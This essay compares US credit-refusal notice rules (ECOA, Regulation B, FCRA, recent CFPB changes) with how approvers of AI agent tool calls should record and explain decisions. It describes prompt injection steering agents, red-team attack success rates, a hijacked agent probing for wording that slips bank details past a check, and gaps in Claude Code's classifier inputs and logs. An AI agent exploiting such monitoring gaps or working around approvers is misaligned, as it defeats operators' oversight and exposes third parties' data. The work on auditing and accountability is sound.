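# What credit decision explanation rules teach about accountability records for autonomous agents

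## How agent actions are approved, and why credit is a useful comparison

An AI agent is a computer program in which a large language model chooses what to do next and does it through software tools, with little step-by-step direction from a person. Agents send email, query databases, transfer funds and run commands. Some of these actions are hard or impossible to undo, so the organisations that run agents often require a check before an agent acts. The check approves or refuses the action, and it may leave a record of the decision and the reasons for it. Engineers have only begun to work out what such a record should contain. Lenders in the United States have dealt with a similar problem for much longer. In 1976 Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to require them to give specific reasons when they turn an applicant down. Detailed rules, lawsuits and statistical methods for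 finding the reasons have followed, along with complaints that the notices are of little use. Designers and auditors of agents can learn from that history if they account for the differences between an agent and a loan applicant.

### Tool calls and the four kinds of approver

A tool is a function or service that an agent can use, such as a web search, a file reader or an email program. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) describes a tool call as the name of a tool together with its arguments and sometimes a target, such as a web address or a file path. A tool call is only a proposed action until software runs it.

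In an invented example, the office manager of a small company asks an agent to send the quarter's figures to the company's outside accountant. The agent finds a spreadsheet of customer records and proposes a call to the email tool, with the accountant's address as the recipient and the spreadsheet as the attachment. The spreadsheet contains the figures, but also customers' names, home addresses and bank details. The company's software refuses the call. The agent then makes a redacted copy with only the figures, proposes to send that, and gets permission.

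Whatever decides whether a proposed action may run is the approver. Operators need one because an agent reads text that other people wrote, and a hidden instruction in a web page or document can steer its choices. The paper on a software framework called *Agentao* (2026) treats the approver as a mathematical function, which in simplified notation is:

$$\text{answer} = D(t, a, s, P)$$

Here t is the tool, a the arguments, s the state of the run so far and P the policy in force. The answer is to allow the call, deny it or ask a person. The same email can get a different answer on Tuesday if the policy or the state of the run has changed since Monday, so a copy of the email alone is not enough to explain the answer.

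There are four kinds of approver. The simplest is a fixed rule, such as one that forbids sending customer data files to an address outside the company. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) tests a system that checks each call against written rules in a median of 53 milliseconds and signs a record of the result. Under a permissive policy, attackers competing for a $5,000 bounty persuaded the agent's model to misbehave 74.6% of the time. Under a restrictive policy, a comparable group failed in all 879 attempts. The two conditions differed in how strict the policy was, so the result is evidence for strictness at least as much as for fixed rules. A policy that also blocked useful work would have scored just as well on this measure.

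A scoring model adds up points for features of the proposed action and refuses the action when the total passes a cut-off. For the spreadsheet, the features might be an outside recipient, bank details in the attachment, the number of customers listed and no earlier mail to that address. The output is a number, so somebody has to work backwards from it to a reason.

A language model can also act as approver, judging the proposed call in its context. The labelling instructions in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) illustrate the task. The reviewer sees the user's request, the agent's earlier steps and the proposed call. It must refuse data exfiltration (moving data somewhere it should not go) whatever authorisation the agent claims, and it must ask a human when the chain of authorisation is unclear. It is hard to tell which rule applies to the accountant's email, which could be exfiltration or an ordinary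 errand with too much in the attachment.

The remaining kind of approver is a person. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform whose agent can show the user a proposed action and wait for a yes or no. By default, the agent can read freely and work within the user's own project files, but it asks before making riskier changes and before submitting any computing job.

Many systems combine these methods. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order in which the system first applies rules that forbid actions, then rules that permit them, and refers whatever is left to a person. A prototype in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) has a language model label each tool by the type of action, the sensitivity of the data and whether the effects reach outsiders. Rules then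 turn the labels into allow, ask or deny, and a doubtful label sends the call to a person. The labels are created when the system first discovers the tool, then stored. If such a prototype refused the accountant's email, part of the explanation would be how the model had labelled the email tool before the email existed.

Most of these arrangements have close counterparts in credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The official comments in the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* deal separately with automatic denials, scoring systems, human judgement and mixtures of scoring and judgement. They do not address reviewers that are language models, which can produce a fluent reason whether or not that reason led to the decision.

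### A credit refusal and its notice

Lawyers call a refusal of credit, or certain unfavourable changes to its terms, an adverse action. The lender must then send an adverse action notice giving the principal reasons, meaning the main factors that actually led to the decision. *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), decided by the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, concerned an inadequate notice. In 1980 Terry Fischl applied for $12,000 of credit towards a $15,000 BMW. The lender's credit supervisor thought Fischl's credit history was too short and saw no sustained monthly payments as large as the car would require. The lender's form letter gave one reason, "credit references are insufficient", and marked the section on outside sources of information as inapplicable, although the lender had used a credit bureau's report. That report wrongly listed one of Fischl's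 two current jobs as a past one. The court found the stated reason misleading, or at best excessively vague. Fischl could not tell from the letter what to improve, what to correct or whether the lender had discriminated.

### What the notices are for, and what carries over

The Senate report on the 1976 amendments, which the Fifth Circuit quoted, gave three purposes: to discourage discrimination, to teach applicants where they fell short, and to let them correct mistakes. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024), a paper on explaining automated decisions, lists nearly the same purposes. Discussions of how the rules work in practice also mention making lenders examine their own decisions.

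Requiring lenders to explain refusals is meant to discourage discrimination, on the theory that a lender who must give a reason will hesitate to base the refusal on race or sex. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that this works only if the notice gives the real grounds, since a lender could otherwise name some innocuous factor. (A 2026 rule narrowed Regulation B's treatment of discrimination but did not change the duty to give notice.) This purpose applies only partly to agents, which have no race or sex themselves. But the people they work for do, and an approver may know who those people are. In Shaw's system, for example, the description of each proposed call includes the caller's identity and role. It would be serious if an approver turned down one group of employees more often than another,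 and a single notice probably wouldn't reveal this, though a large set of records might.

The use of explanations to correct errors applies to agent approvals almost as fully as it does to credit. Like Fischl's lender, an approver works from a description, and the description can be wrong. Shaw notes that the code which passes a tool call to the approver may lose an argument, rewrite a host name or change a number. Suppose the company's software refused to send an email to the accountant because its contact list was out of date and it didn't recognize the address. A notice with the words "unknown recipient" would let the office manager fix the list. The agent should not be able to get the list changed just by claiming it is wrong, because an attacker who controlled the agent would make the same claim.

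One hope for credit explanations is that they will show people how to qualify next time, but credit scholars know they can fall short of this. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) distinguishes a justification, which tells applicants what counted against them, from guidance, which tells them what change would bring a different answer. "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" is a justification. It would be guidance to tell the applicant that the lender would have approved the request if they had earned $5,000 more. Credit law asks for a justification, and lenders tend to give a vague one.

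Agents can make better use of guidance than borrowers can, because an agent can delete three columns and try again within seconds, while a borrower may need six months to get a raise. Credit has a form for something like the redacted spreadsheet. Lenders can use Form C-4, a sample notice in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, to refuse the terms requested and offer others in the same letter. Shaw's approver can similarly return changes that the caller must make to the arguments before the call goes out. But a hijacked agent will use the same advice to find a wording or a file format that gets the bank details through. So the purpose of giving guidance carries over to errands that have an acceptable version, but not to actions that no change of detail should make permissible.

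Of the effects of credit explanation rules, self-examination carries over best to agents. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) quotes an officer of a lender who said that the rules force developers to ask whether they would be "comfortable telling the world" about each variable they choose. This is thin evidence, since it is one officer's remark, and the paper also cites analysts who think the notices have little practical value for consumers. Still, developers ask this question before anyone applies, and the refused party doesn't have to do anything. A company that has to write "refused because the recipient uses a free email service" must decide whether that is a good reason.

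### Where an agent differs from a borrower

Three differences limit the comparison. An agent that is refused has no legally protected interests, the person harmed is often a third party who made no request, and a wrongful approval may do more damage than a wrongful refusal.

Fischl could sue, and the Fifth Circuit reminded the trial court that damages under the Act may cover lost money, injury to credit reputation, and humiliation or embarrassment. The Act gives an agent no such claim. This matters because the credit system relies on refused applicants to read their notices, object to bad ones and occasionally go to court. An agent that receives a poor reason will try something else. The office manager might complain about the delay, if the agent mentions it. Any duty to give reasons for refusing an agent therefore has to rest on what people need from those reasons, whether they are users,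 operators or people outside the company.

The customers in the spreadsheet made no request, so a system copied from credit would send them nothing. When credit is refused, the person refused is normally the one who bears the loss and gets the letter. With the accountant's email, the software refuses the agent, but the office manager waits, and the customers suffer if the approver lets the wrong file through. The report on managing agents that accompanies the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes affected parties among those to whom an agent's decisions are opaque.

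Being refused credit did Fischl little harm, since a local bank soon lent the $12,000 at a lower rate of interest. Other refusals can hurt people far more, and the notice rules concentrate on refusals. A lender can communicate an approval just by handing over the card or the money. With agents, a mistaken approval often does more harm than a mistaken refusal, as when an agent is allowed to send bank details to a stranger, because nobody can recall the details once the stranger has read them.

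A little arithmetic shows what follows. Let p be the probability that a proposed action is harmful, H the damage if the approver lets a harmful action run, and c the cost of blocking a harmless one. Approval makes sense only when

$$pH < (1-p)c, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < \frac{c}{c+H}.$$

If the harm from a bad action (H) is a hundred times the loss from blocking a harmless one (c), the approver should refuse any action with more than about a 1% chance of harm. It should therefore refuse an action with a 3% chance of harm, even though 97 of every 100 such actions would do no damage. Because this rule blocks many harmless actions, agents and their users will need reasons they can act on. But the more harmful mistakes will be approvals, for which the notice rules don't require reasons. Sending more decisions to people also has a drawback. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent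 Design Patterns* warns that users who see too many requests start to click "approve" by reflex.

### The reason notice and the decision record

A single decision can produce two documents. A reason notice is a short statement of reasons for someone who must act on the decision or whom it affects. A decision record is the full log entry for one approval or refusal, which the operator keeps for later inspection. Credit law has separate rules for each. One section of Regulation B covers what the lender tells the applicant, and another, the CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention*, covers what the lender must keep, including the information used in the evaluation and a copy of any written notice. When an applicant withdraws an application, the lender owes no notice but must still keep the file.

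For the first version of the accountant's email, the reason notice might be two sentences: "The attachment contains customers' bank details and the recipient is outside the company. A copy without those details may be acceptable." The decision record would need much more, including the office manager's request, the exact file and address, the policy in force, the output of each rule or reviewer, the text of the notice and what happened next. The redacted copy would get its own record. Bengio and colleagues ask developers to log inputs, tool calls, their parameters and outputs, outcomes, and the agent's reasoning, so that authorised people can reconstruct a decision. Including much of that in a notice could expose customer data or show a hijacked agent how the policy works.

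An agent can also receive a refusal that has no decision record. Shaw ran one policy at four checkpoints, including one that a coding agent runs before each tool call. The policy capped the number of search results at 100, and a test call requested 10³⁰. Three checkpoints consulted the policy, refused the call and recorded the refusal. The coding agent's checkpoint could not process a number that large, treated the failure as oversized input and never consulted the policy. In sessions set to refuse calls when a check could not be completed, it blocked the call without a decision record. In the others it did not stop the call, and the only trace was a counter of what Shaw calls evidence gaps, which are calls with no decision record.

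## What United States law requires after a credit refusal

The duty to explain a refusal of credit comes from an Act of Congress, its implementing regulation, and the official comments on that regulation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The comments contain most of the detail that a designer of decision records could borrow. The source of a rule also matters to anyone who relies on compliance advice, because the CFPB has recently withdrawn some of its guidance and rewritten parts of the regulation, while leaving the rules on notices unchanged.

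### From the 1974 Act to section 1002.9

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as Congress first passed it in October 1974, prohibited only discrimination by sex or marital status and did not require lenders to explain their decisions. The amendments of March 1976 extended the prohibition to race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of rights under consumer credit law. They also required lenders to give reasons, a duty that took effect a year later. Under the United States Code's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2020), a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within thirty days of receiving a completed application. An applicant who suffers adverse action has a right to a statement of specific reasons.

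The Federal Reserve Board wrote the first version of Regulation B. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 moved responsibility for it to the CFPB, which republished it in December 2011 with only technical changes, according to the CFPB's latest amending rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). Section 1002.9 sets the notice requirements, and the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* interprets them paragraph by paragraph. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires "specific" reasons, the regulation adds that they must be the principal ones, and the comments add that they must describe factors the lender actually considered.

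### Which decisions require a notice

Adverse action includes refusing or revoking credit, changing the terms of an existing arrangement, and refusing to lend substantially the amount, or on substantially the terms, that the applicant requested. The Act excludes a refusal of further credit to a borrower who is behind on payments. Regulation B also excludes changes to all or substantially all of a class of accounts, so a bank owes a notice when it lowers one customer's card limit but not when it raises the rate on every card of that type.

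The CFPB's definition also excludes refusals of credit that the law forbids the lender to extend and of types of credit that the lender does not offer. A bank that makes no student loans, for example, owes no adverse action notice to someone who asks for one. The second exclusion does not cover requests for different terms on a type of credit the lender does offer. If a bank makes car loans for up to five years and refuses a request for seven, it has taken adverse action unless the applicant accepts a counteroffer.

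An informal conversation can also become an application. A loan officer who looks at a customer's finances, describes what the customer could borrow and explains how to apply has answered an inquiry. If the officer instead tells the customer that the bank would not approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy, the CFPB treats the bank as having denied an application, and the bank must send a notice. Whether a conversation counts as an application depends on what the lender did with the information, regardless of what anyone called the conversation. The notice does not have to contain the words "adverse action".

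### Deadlines, counteroffers and missing information

The lender must notify the applicant within thirty days of receiving all the information it normally considers, and mailing the letter counts as notification. The lender also has thirty days to give notice after taking adverse action on an incomplete application or an existing account.

If an applicant asks for $14,000 and the lender makes a counteroffer of $10,000, refusing the larger sum becomes adverse action only if the applicant does not take the smaller one. In that case the lender must send a notice within 90 days of making the counteroffer. It can avoid a second letter by putting the refusal, the reasons and the offer in the first, as in Form C-4. For lenders that keep them separate, *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, published in the Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook,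 recommends a control to make sure the later notice goes out. The control is necessary because when an applicant doesn't reply, nobody makes a new decision that would prompt the letter. The same gap arises when an approver proposes changed arguments to an agent and the agent drops the task without replying.

When an application is missing information, a lender can deny it as incomplete or send a notice of incompleteness. The notice must list what the lender needs, set a reasonable period for supplying it, and warn that the lender will otherwise stop considering the application. If the applicant supplies the information in time, the lender must decide the application and notify the applicant in the usual way. If the information arrives late, the lender may require a new application.

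Under the comments, if an application lacks an item but contains enough information for a decision, a lender that refuses it on that information must give the actual reasons and cannot cite the missing item. This rule transfers well to agents. Suppose the call to email the customer spreadsheet lacked a subject line, but the approver refused it because the attachment contained bank details. Giving "missing argument" as the reason would misstate why the approver refused the call, even though the subject line was missing. The agent would then add a subject line and try again.

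### What the letter contains

The notice must be in writing and include the action taken, the lender's name and address, a statement of the Act's prohibition on discrimination, and the name and address of the federal agency that administers compliance for that lender. The lender must also either give its specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) assigns sample Forms C-1 to C-4 to notices that give reasons and Form C-5 to notices of the right to request them.

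A lender that discloses only the applicant's right to a statement of reasons must also give the name, address and telephone number of a person or office that can provide it. The applicant has 60 days to ask, and the lender has 30 days to answer. If each side uses its full time, the applicant learns the reasons 120 days after completing the application (30 days for the notice of refusal, 60 for the request and 30 for the answer). This procedure is a poor model for an agent, which needs to know what to change before its next step. It better suits a person who enquires later, provided the reason was on file from the start.

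Business borrowers have weaker rights to notice and reasons than consumers. If a company had revenue above $1 million in its previous financial year, the lender must tell it the decision within a reasonable time, but can do so orally. The lender must give written reasons only if the company asks for them in writing within 60 days. For most smaller companies, the rules are close to those for consumers. A lender that handled no more than 150 applications in the previous year can give all its notices orally, including the reasons.

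When an intermediary, such as a broker, sends one application to several lenders and the applicant accepts credit from one, the others need not send notices. Otherwise, each lender that refused must notify the applicant, directly or through the intermediary. A single letter may cover them all, but it must identify which lender relied on each reason it gives. A lender is not liable for the intermediary's mistake if it supplied accurate information on time and kept reasonable procedures to prevent such mistakes. An agent that reports a refusal to its user is also an intermediary and can misstate the reason. By analogy, the approver's operator should at least be able to show that the agent received an accurate reason.

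### The official comments on reasons

Regulation B expressly rejects the explanations that a refusal was based on the lender's internal standards or policies, or that the applicant did not reach a qualifying score. These explanations could apply to almost anyone the lender turned down, so an applicant cannot learn from them what to correct or improve. "Blocked by policy" has the same defect when an approver gives it as the reason for refusing a tool call.

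Under the CFPB's comments on paragraph 9(b)(2), the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored. If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons can relate only to items in that system. If a person made the decision, the reasons must relate to the parts of the applicant's record that person reviewed. A loan officer who never looked at the employment history therefore cannot cite it afterwards, even if it would have justified the refusal.

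A lender with a scoring system must disclose every factor that was a principal reason for the refusal, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The comments give "age of automobile" as an example. Without this rule, lenders could replace an odd-looking reason with a respectable one. The comments leave lenders some freedom in how they calculate which factors were principal, and the method they choose can change which factors they disclose.

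Lenders need not give a fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. This advice conflicts with the ban on omitting a principal reason when a lender has five principal reasons. The safer reading is that the lender should list all five, because the ban is a requirement. A designer who sets four as the maximum in a log would be limiting the evidence based on advice about what helps applicants.

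The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the applicant's residence was too short or how long would have been enough. This comment is the least worth copying for agent approvals. Under the same standard, "attachment" could be the whole reason given for refusing the accountant's email, and the agent would have to guess whether the size, format or contents had caused the problem.

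### Refusals in systems with several stages

A lender may refuse certain applications automatically, score the rest, and pass the doubtful ones to a loan officer. The comments tie the reasons for a refusal to the part of the process that the applicant failed. The table applies the comments to the spreadsheet of customer records, using invented stages.

| What happened to the applicant | Where the reasons must come from | Counterpart for the accountant's email |
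|---|---|---|
| The record contained an automatic-denial factor, such as a bankruptcy | That specific factor | A fixed rule forbids sending bank details outside the company, and the reason is the bank details |
| The score was too low | The factors in the scoring system | The risk total was too high, and the reasons are the features that raised it |
| The score was high enough, but a loan officer refused | The factors that the officer reviewed, even if the system had also scored them | The risk total was acceptable, but a later reviewer refused, and the reasons are what that reviewer considered |
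| The score fell in a grey band, and a loan officer then refused | Both the scoring system and the officer's review | The risk total was borderline and a reviewer then refused, so the reasons come from both |

The same rules apply when a loan officer reviews the application before the scoring system does. They prevent a lender from choosing the most presentable reason from any stage of its process. A lender can follow them only if it knows at which stage the application failed, so an agent's approver has to record the result of each stage as well as the final decision.

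Naming the failed stage may still not reveal the source of an error. If the language model in the prototype described earlier had wrongly labelled an internal messaging tool as one that reaches outsiders, the rules would refuse harmless calls to it, which would be correct given that label. A reason taken from the rules stage, such as "recipient outside the company", would describe the decision accurately but would not expose the bad label. Lenders have an equivalent problem when a credit bureau supplies wrong data, and a separate statute deals with it.

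### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act adds

The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to anyone who takes adverse action based even partly on a consumer report, including lenders, employers, landlords and insurers. They must give the consumer a notice that identifies the agency that supplied the report. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Adverse Action Notices and Disclosures*, a compliance reference, the notice must also explain that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. The notice must tell the consumer about the right to get a copy of the report and to dispute its accuracy or completeness with the agency. It can be oral, written or electronic, and the statute sets no deadline for it.

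If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or up to five if the number of enquiries about the consumer was one of them. Key factors differ from the principal reasons for a refusal because they explain only the score, which may be just one of many things the lender weighed. Under the CFPB's comments, a lender does not meet its duty to give specific reasons for the refusal by listing key factors or stating that it obtained a report. If the lender refused because a report showed unpaid debts, the notice has to cite those debts.

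The two Acts also differ when several people apply together. Regulation B lets a creditor notify only one applicant, who must be the primary applicant if it is clear who that is. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* interprets the Fair Credit Reporting Act as requiring notice to every consumer whose report contributed to the refusal. Notifying each of them makes sense because each person has a separate file and only that person is likely to spot a mistake in it.

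An approver may need an explanation that gives the source of the facts, such as the company's contact list, as well as the reason for the decision.

### Two letters to one applicant

Suppose Ruth Alvarez applies to Lakeside Auto Finance, an invented lender, for $14,000 to buy a used truck. By September 3, 2026, Lakeside has her application and a credit report, which is all it normally considers, so the thirty days begin. Its scoring system requires 200 points, and she gets 171. Three items account for nearly all the shortfall: the truck is thirteen years old, she has been in her job for four months, and the report lists two late card payments in the past year. The system also gives points for the credit bureau's score, on which she does slightly better than average. The following letter should comply with both Acts.

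> Lakeside Auto Finance
> 40 Mill Street, Dayton, Ohio 45402
>
> September 21, 2026
>
> Dear Ms. Alvarez:
>
> We have denied your application for a loan of $14,000. Our principal reasons are:
>
> - Age of automobile
> - Length of time in present job
> - Late payments on credit card account
>
> We relied partly on a report from Tri-River Credit Bureau, 9 Canal Road, Columbus, Ohio 43215, telephone 800-555-0142. The bureau did not make this decision and cannot tell you the specific reasons for it. You have a right to a free copy of the report from the bureau if you ask within 60 days of receiving this letter. If you find anything inaccurate or incomplete in it, you have a right to dispute it with the bureau.
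>
> We also used a credit score that Tri-River calculated on September 3, 2026. Your score was 668, on a scale from 300 to 850. The key factors that lowered it were card balances close to their limits, recent late payments and the short history of your accounts.
>
> The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants because of race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, or age (if the applicant is able to enter into a binding contract); because any of their income comes from public assistance; or because they have in good faith used their rights under the Consumer Credit Protection Act. The agency that administers this law for Lakeside is the Federal Trade Commission, Washington, DC 20580.

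The letter's last paragraph paraphrases the regulation, but a real lender would normally copy the regulation's wording. The next letter follows the same decision.

> Lakeside Auto Finance
>
> October 15, 2026
>
> Dear Ms. Alvarez:
>
> Thank you for choosing Lakeside. We regret that your application did not meet our lending standards, for these reasons:
>
> - Qualifying score not reached
> - Value of collateral not sufficient
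> - Card balances close to their limits
>
> We used a credit report in making this decision.

This letter is twelve days late. It cites lending standards and a qualifying score, the two explanations that Regulation B rejects. "Value of collateral" is close to the real reason, but Lakeside scored the truck's age, not its value. Alvarez might offer a larger down payment on the same truck, which would not recover the points she lost on its age. Paying down her card balances would probably not help much either, because they lowered the bureau's score, which did not lead to the refusal. The letter omits two principal reasons, her time in the job and the late payments. It also leaves out the bureau's name and her rights, so she cannot easily check whether she made those payments late. The credit score, the lender's address, the statement about discrimination and the name of the federal agency are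 missing too.

Alvarez can't tell from the compliant letter whether a ten-year-old truck would have been acceptable or how long she needs to stay in her job. But the letter does point her to the right facts, and she can check all three.

### The withdrawn circulars

Lenders increasingly use models with far more inputs than Lakeside's, some of which have no obvious connection with money. The CFPB addressed these models in two circulars, which are statements of policy for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said that a lender must give specific reasons even when its algorithm is too complex for the lender to identify them accurately, and that failing to understand its own methods is no defence. A lender may not use an algorithm for credit decisions if the algorithm prevents it from giving accurate reasons. In a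 footnote, the CFPB warned that methods for estimating afterwards which inputs mattered only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for some models.

In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB (2024) said that lenders could not tick the nearest reason on the checklists in its sample forms if it was not the one they had used. They had to change the form or write in the real reason under "other". If an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender treated the profession as a guide to future income. If a lender cut a customer's credit line because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably not be enough either, and the lender would likely need to give details such as the type of business. The CFPB cited the Federal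 Trade Commission's 2008 allegation that the lender CompuCredit limited credit lines on the basis of behaviour that included shopping at pawn shops and night clubs.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. Compliance guides that present the circulars as current requirements are therefore wrong, but much of their content still applies. The circulars themselves never bound lenders, as the CFPB acknowledged in the second one. They quoted the Act, the regulation and the official comments, none of which the withdrawal changed. For instance, the ban on ticking the closest factor comes from the comments on the sample forms in Appendix C. Under the same comments, a lender that considers only references from banks and similar institutions should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

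The withdrawal removed the CFPB's stated view of how these texts apply to new cases. A court could still hold that "insufficient projected income" is too vague a description of someone's profession, or that a model's complexity is no excuse, since section 1002.9 contains no exception for it. But a refused applicant can no longer cite the circulars as the agency's current position, and a lender has less reason to expect the agency to act on them.

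### The 2026 rule and the court challenges

The CFPB published a larger change on 22 April 2026. Venable, in *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), called it the most significant revision of the regulation since its implementation. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). It removed disparate impact from Regulation B, the doctrine under which a policy that is neutral on its face can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group and the lender cannot justify it. The CFPB now holds that the Act does not authorise such claims. Intentional discrimination remains unlawful, including deliberately using a neutral criterion as a stand-in for a protected characteristic. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special purpose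 credit programmes, which lenders set up for groups that would otherwise not get credit.

The CFPB's amendments did not change the duty to give notice. They cover sections 1002.4, 1002.6, 1002.8 and 1002.15 and several sets of comments, but not section 1002.9 or its comments. Under the revised text, a lender that turns someone down as ineligible for a special purpose programme must still send the notice that section 1002.9 requires. The CFPB also determined that the rule creates no new or revised disclosure requirements. A lender in December 2026 therefore has the same duty to give specific, accurate, principal reasons as it had before the circulars appeared.

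The rule does affect what an applicant or a regulator can do with the reasons. Suppose Lakeside's points for time in a job led it to refuse many more women than men. Its letters would still have to name the factor, but under the revised regulation the pattern alone would no longer be a violation. The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry (2026) in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Another rule, of 1 May 2026, removed reasons for denial from the data that lenders to small businesses must report to the government, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. Applicants keep their right to those reasons, but the regulator will have less data to search for patterns.

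Two lawsuits challenge the April rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and other plaintiffs, including the advocacy group Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, filed the earlier one on 27 May 2026 in the federal district court in Washington, DC (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). Consumer Finance Monitor reported that they did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect while the case continued. Under the court's schedule, the two sides file briefs until 12 January 2027.

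The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations in Massachusetts filed the other suit on 29 October 2026, in the federal court for that state. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs with the Legal Defense Fund, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Both suits challenge the changes on disparate impact, discouragement and special purpose programmes. The rule did not change section 1002.9, so lenders will owe applicants the same notice whichever side wins.

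## Deciding which approvals and refusals to record

Credit law can leave approvals unexplained partly because bad ones come to light when the borrower stops paying. The lender bears the loss, so it has good reason to review the application, which it still has on file. A bad approval of an agent's action may go unnoticed. If the approver lets an agent email the customer spreadsheet to a stranger, there is no missed payment to reveal the mistake, and the customers it harms don't know that the email exists. A designer who copied the credit rule would keep reasons for refusals and almost nothing about approvals. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, is a useful test of that design because Anthropic has published how its automated approver works and how often it errs.

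### Approval fatigue and the move to auto mode

Claude Code originally asked its user before running most commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Anthropic attributes such rates partly to approval fatigue, the habit of approving by reflex. The rates alone don't prove this, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of proposed actions if one in a thousand were harmful.

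An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Claude Code's automated approver blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Their own code wasn't at risk, so they may have been less careful than an engineer with a live database. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline, because the stakes were the same throughout the session.

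An entry that reads "approved by user" is weak evidence that anyone considered the action. Claude Code's optional tracing measures how long each call waited for a permission decision. An auditor could reasonably give little weight to a one-second approval on the sixtieth prompt.

In auto mode, a language model called the classifier replaces most of the prompts. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. Later versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan, except in cases such as organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for health data.

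### How auto mode reaches a decision

Claude Code checks actions in a fixed order, according to Anthropic's documentation. It first applies any written rules of the user or the organisation, which can deny an action, allow it or require a prompt. If none of these rules covers the action, Claude Code automatically allows read-only actions, as well as edits to files in the working directory other than certain protected files. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and calls to outside services. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, so that the classifier reviews those commands too.

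The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups, and the project's standing instructions. Claude Code withholds the agent's own prose, which could sway the classifier towards allowing an action, and the results of tool calls, which might contain hostile text. A quick filter, instructed to err towards blocking, first gives a yes or no answer. If it flags the action, the model processes the same material again in a second stage and generates reasoning before its answer.

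Suppose the office manager's agent ran in auto mode with a connected email tool and no rule about email. The classifier's default rules block sending sensitive details to other people unless the user's own message authorised those details for that recipient. The office manager asked for the quarter's figures and said nothing about bank details, so the rule would apply. But the classifier would not see what the agent had read in the spreadsheet. It would have to decide from the request, the tool call and perhaps the file's name. A record of the decision should therefore include what the classifier received, which may be much less than the company's files contain.

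After a refusal, the agent gets a reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. In most sessions the reason is only the name of a rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If an unattended run has nobody to ask, the refused action does not run and the agent carries on with other work.

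People also decide some cases from the start. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, who configured auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages. With that setting, a person would have to approve even the redacted spreadsheet.

### What Claude Code keeps about its decisions

A tab in Claude Code's permissions dialog lists the classifier's recent refusals. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the user can read the refused command there and mark it for retry. The list omits refusals made without a verdict from the classifier, for example because its response was unreadable.

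Operators who want a lasting log can attach their own programs, called hooks, to events in Claude Code. Anthropic's hooks reference describes an event that occurs whenever auto mode denies a call, even without a verdict. The event supplies the tool's name, the full input, an identifier and the reason for the denial. It does not occur when a person or a written rule denies the call. The classifier's approvals have no matching event. A hook can log every completed call with its input and result, but not why the classifier allowed it.

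Telemetry, which an organisation has to switch on, records both approvals and refusals. According to Anthropic's monitoring guide, each permission decision produces an entry with an identifier, the answer and the source of the decision. But the source is labelled "config" whether the decision came from a written rule, the permission mode or the list of inherently safe tools. An auditor cannot tell from the entry whether the classifier reviewed the call. By default, the entry also leaves out the call's arguments and gives every user-connected tool the same generic name. The approved email to the accountant would appear only as an accepted call to a connected tool.

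These defaults resemble the credit rule. A refusal comes with a reason, and an approval leaves at most a bare entry.

### The approver in OpenAI's Codex

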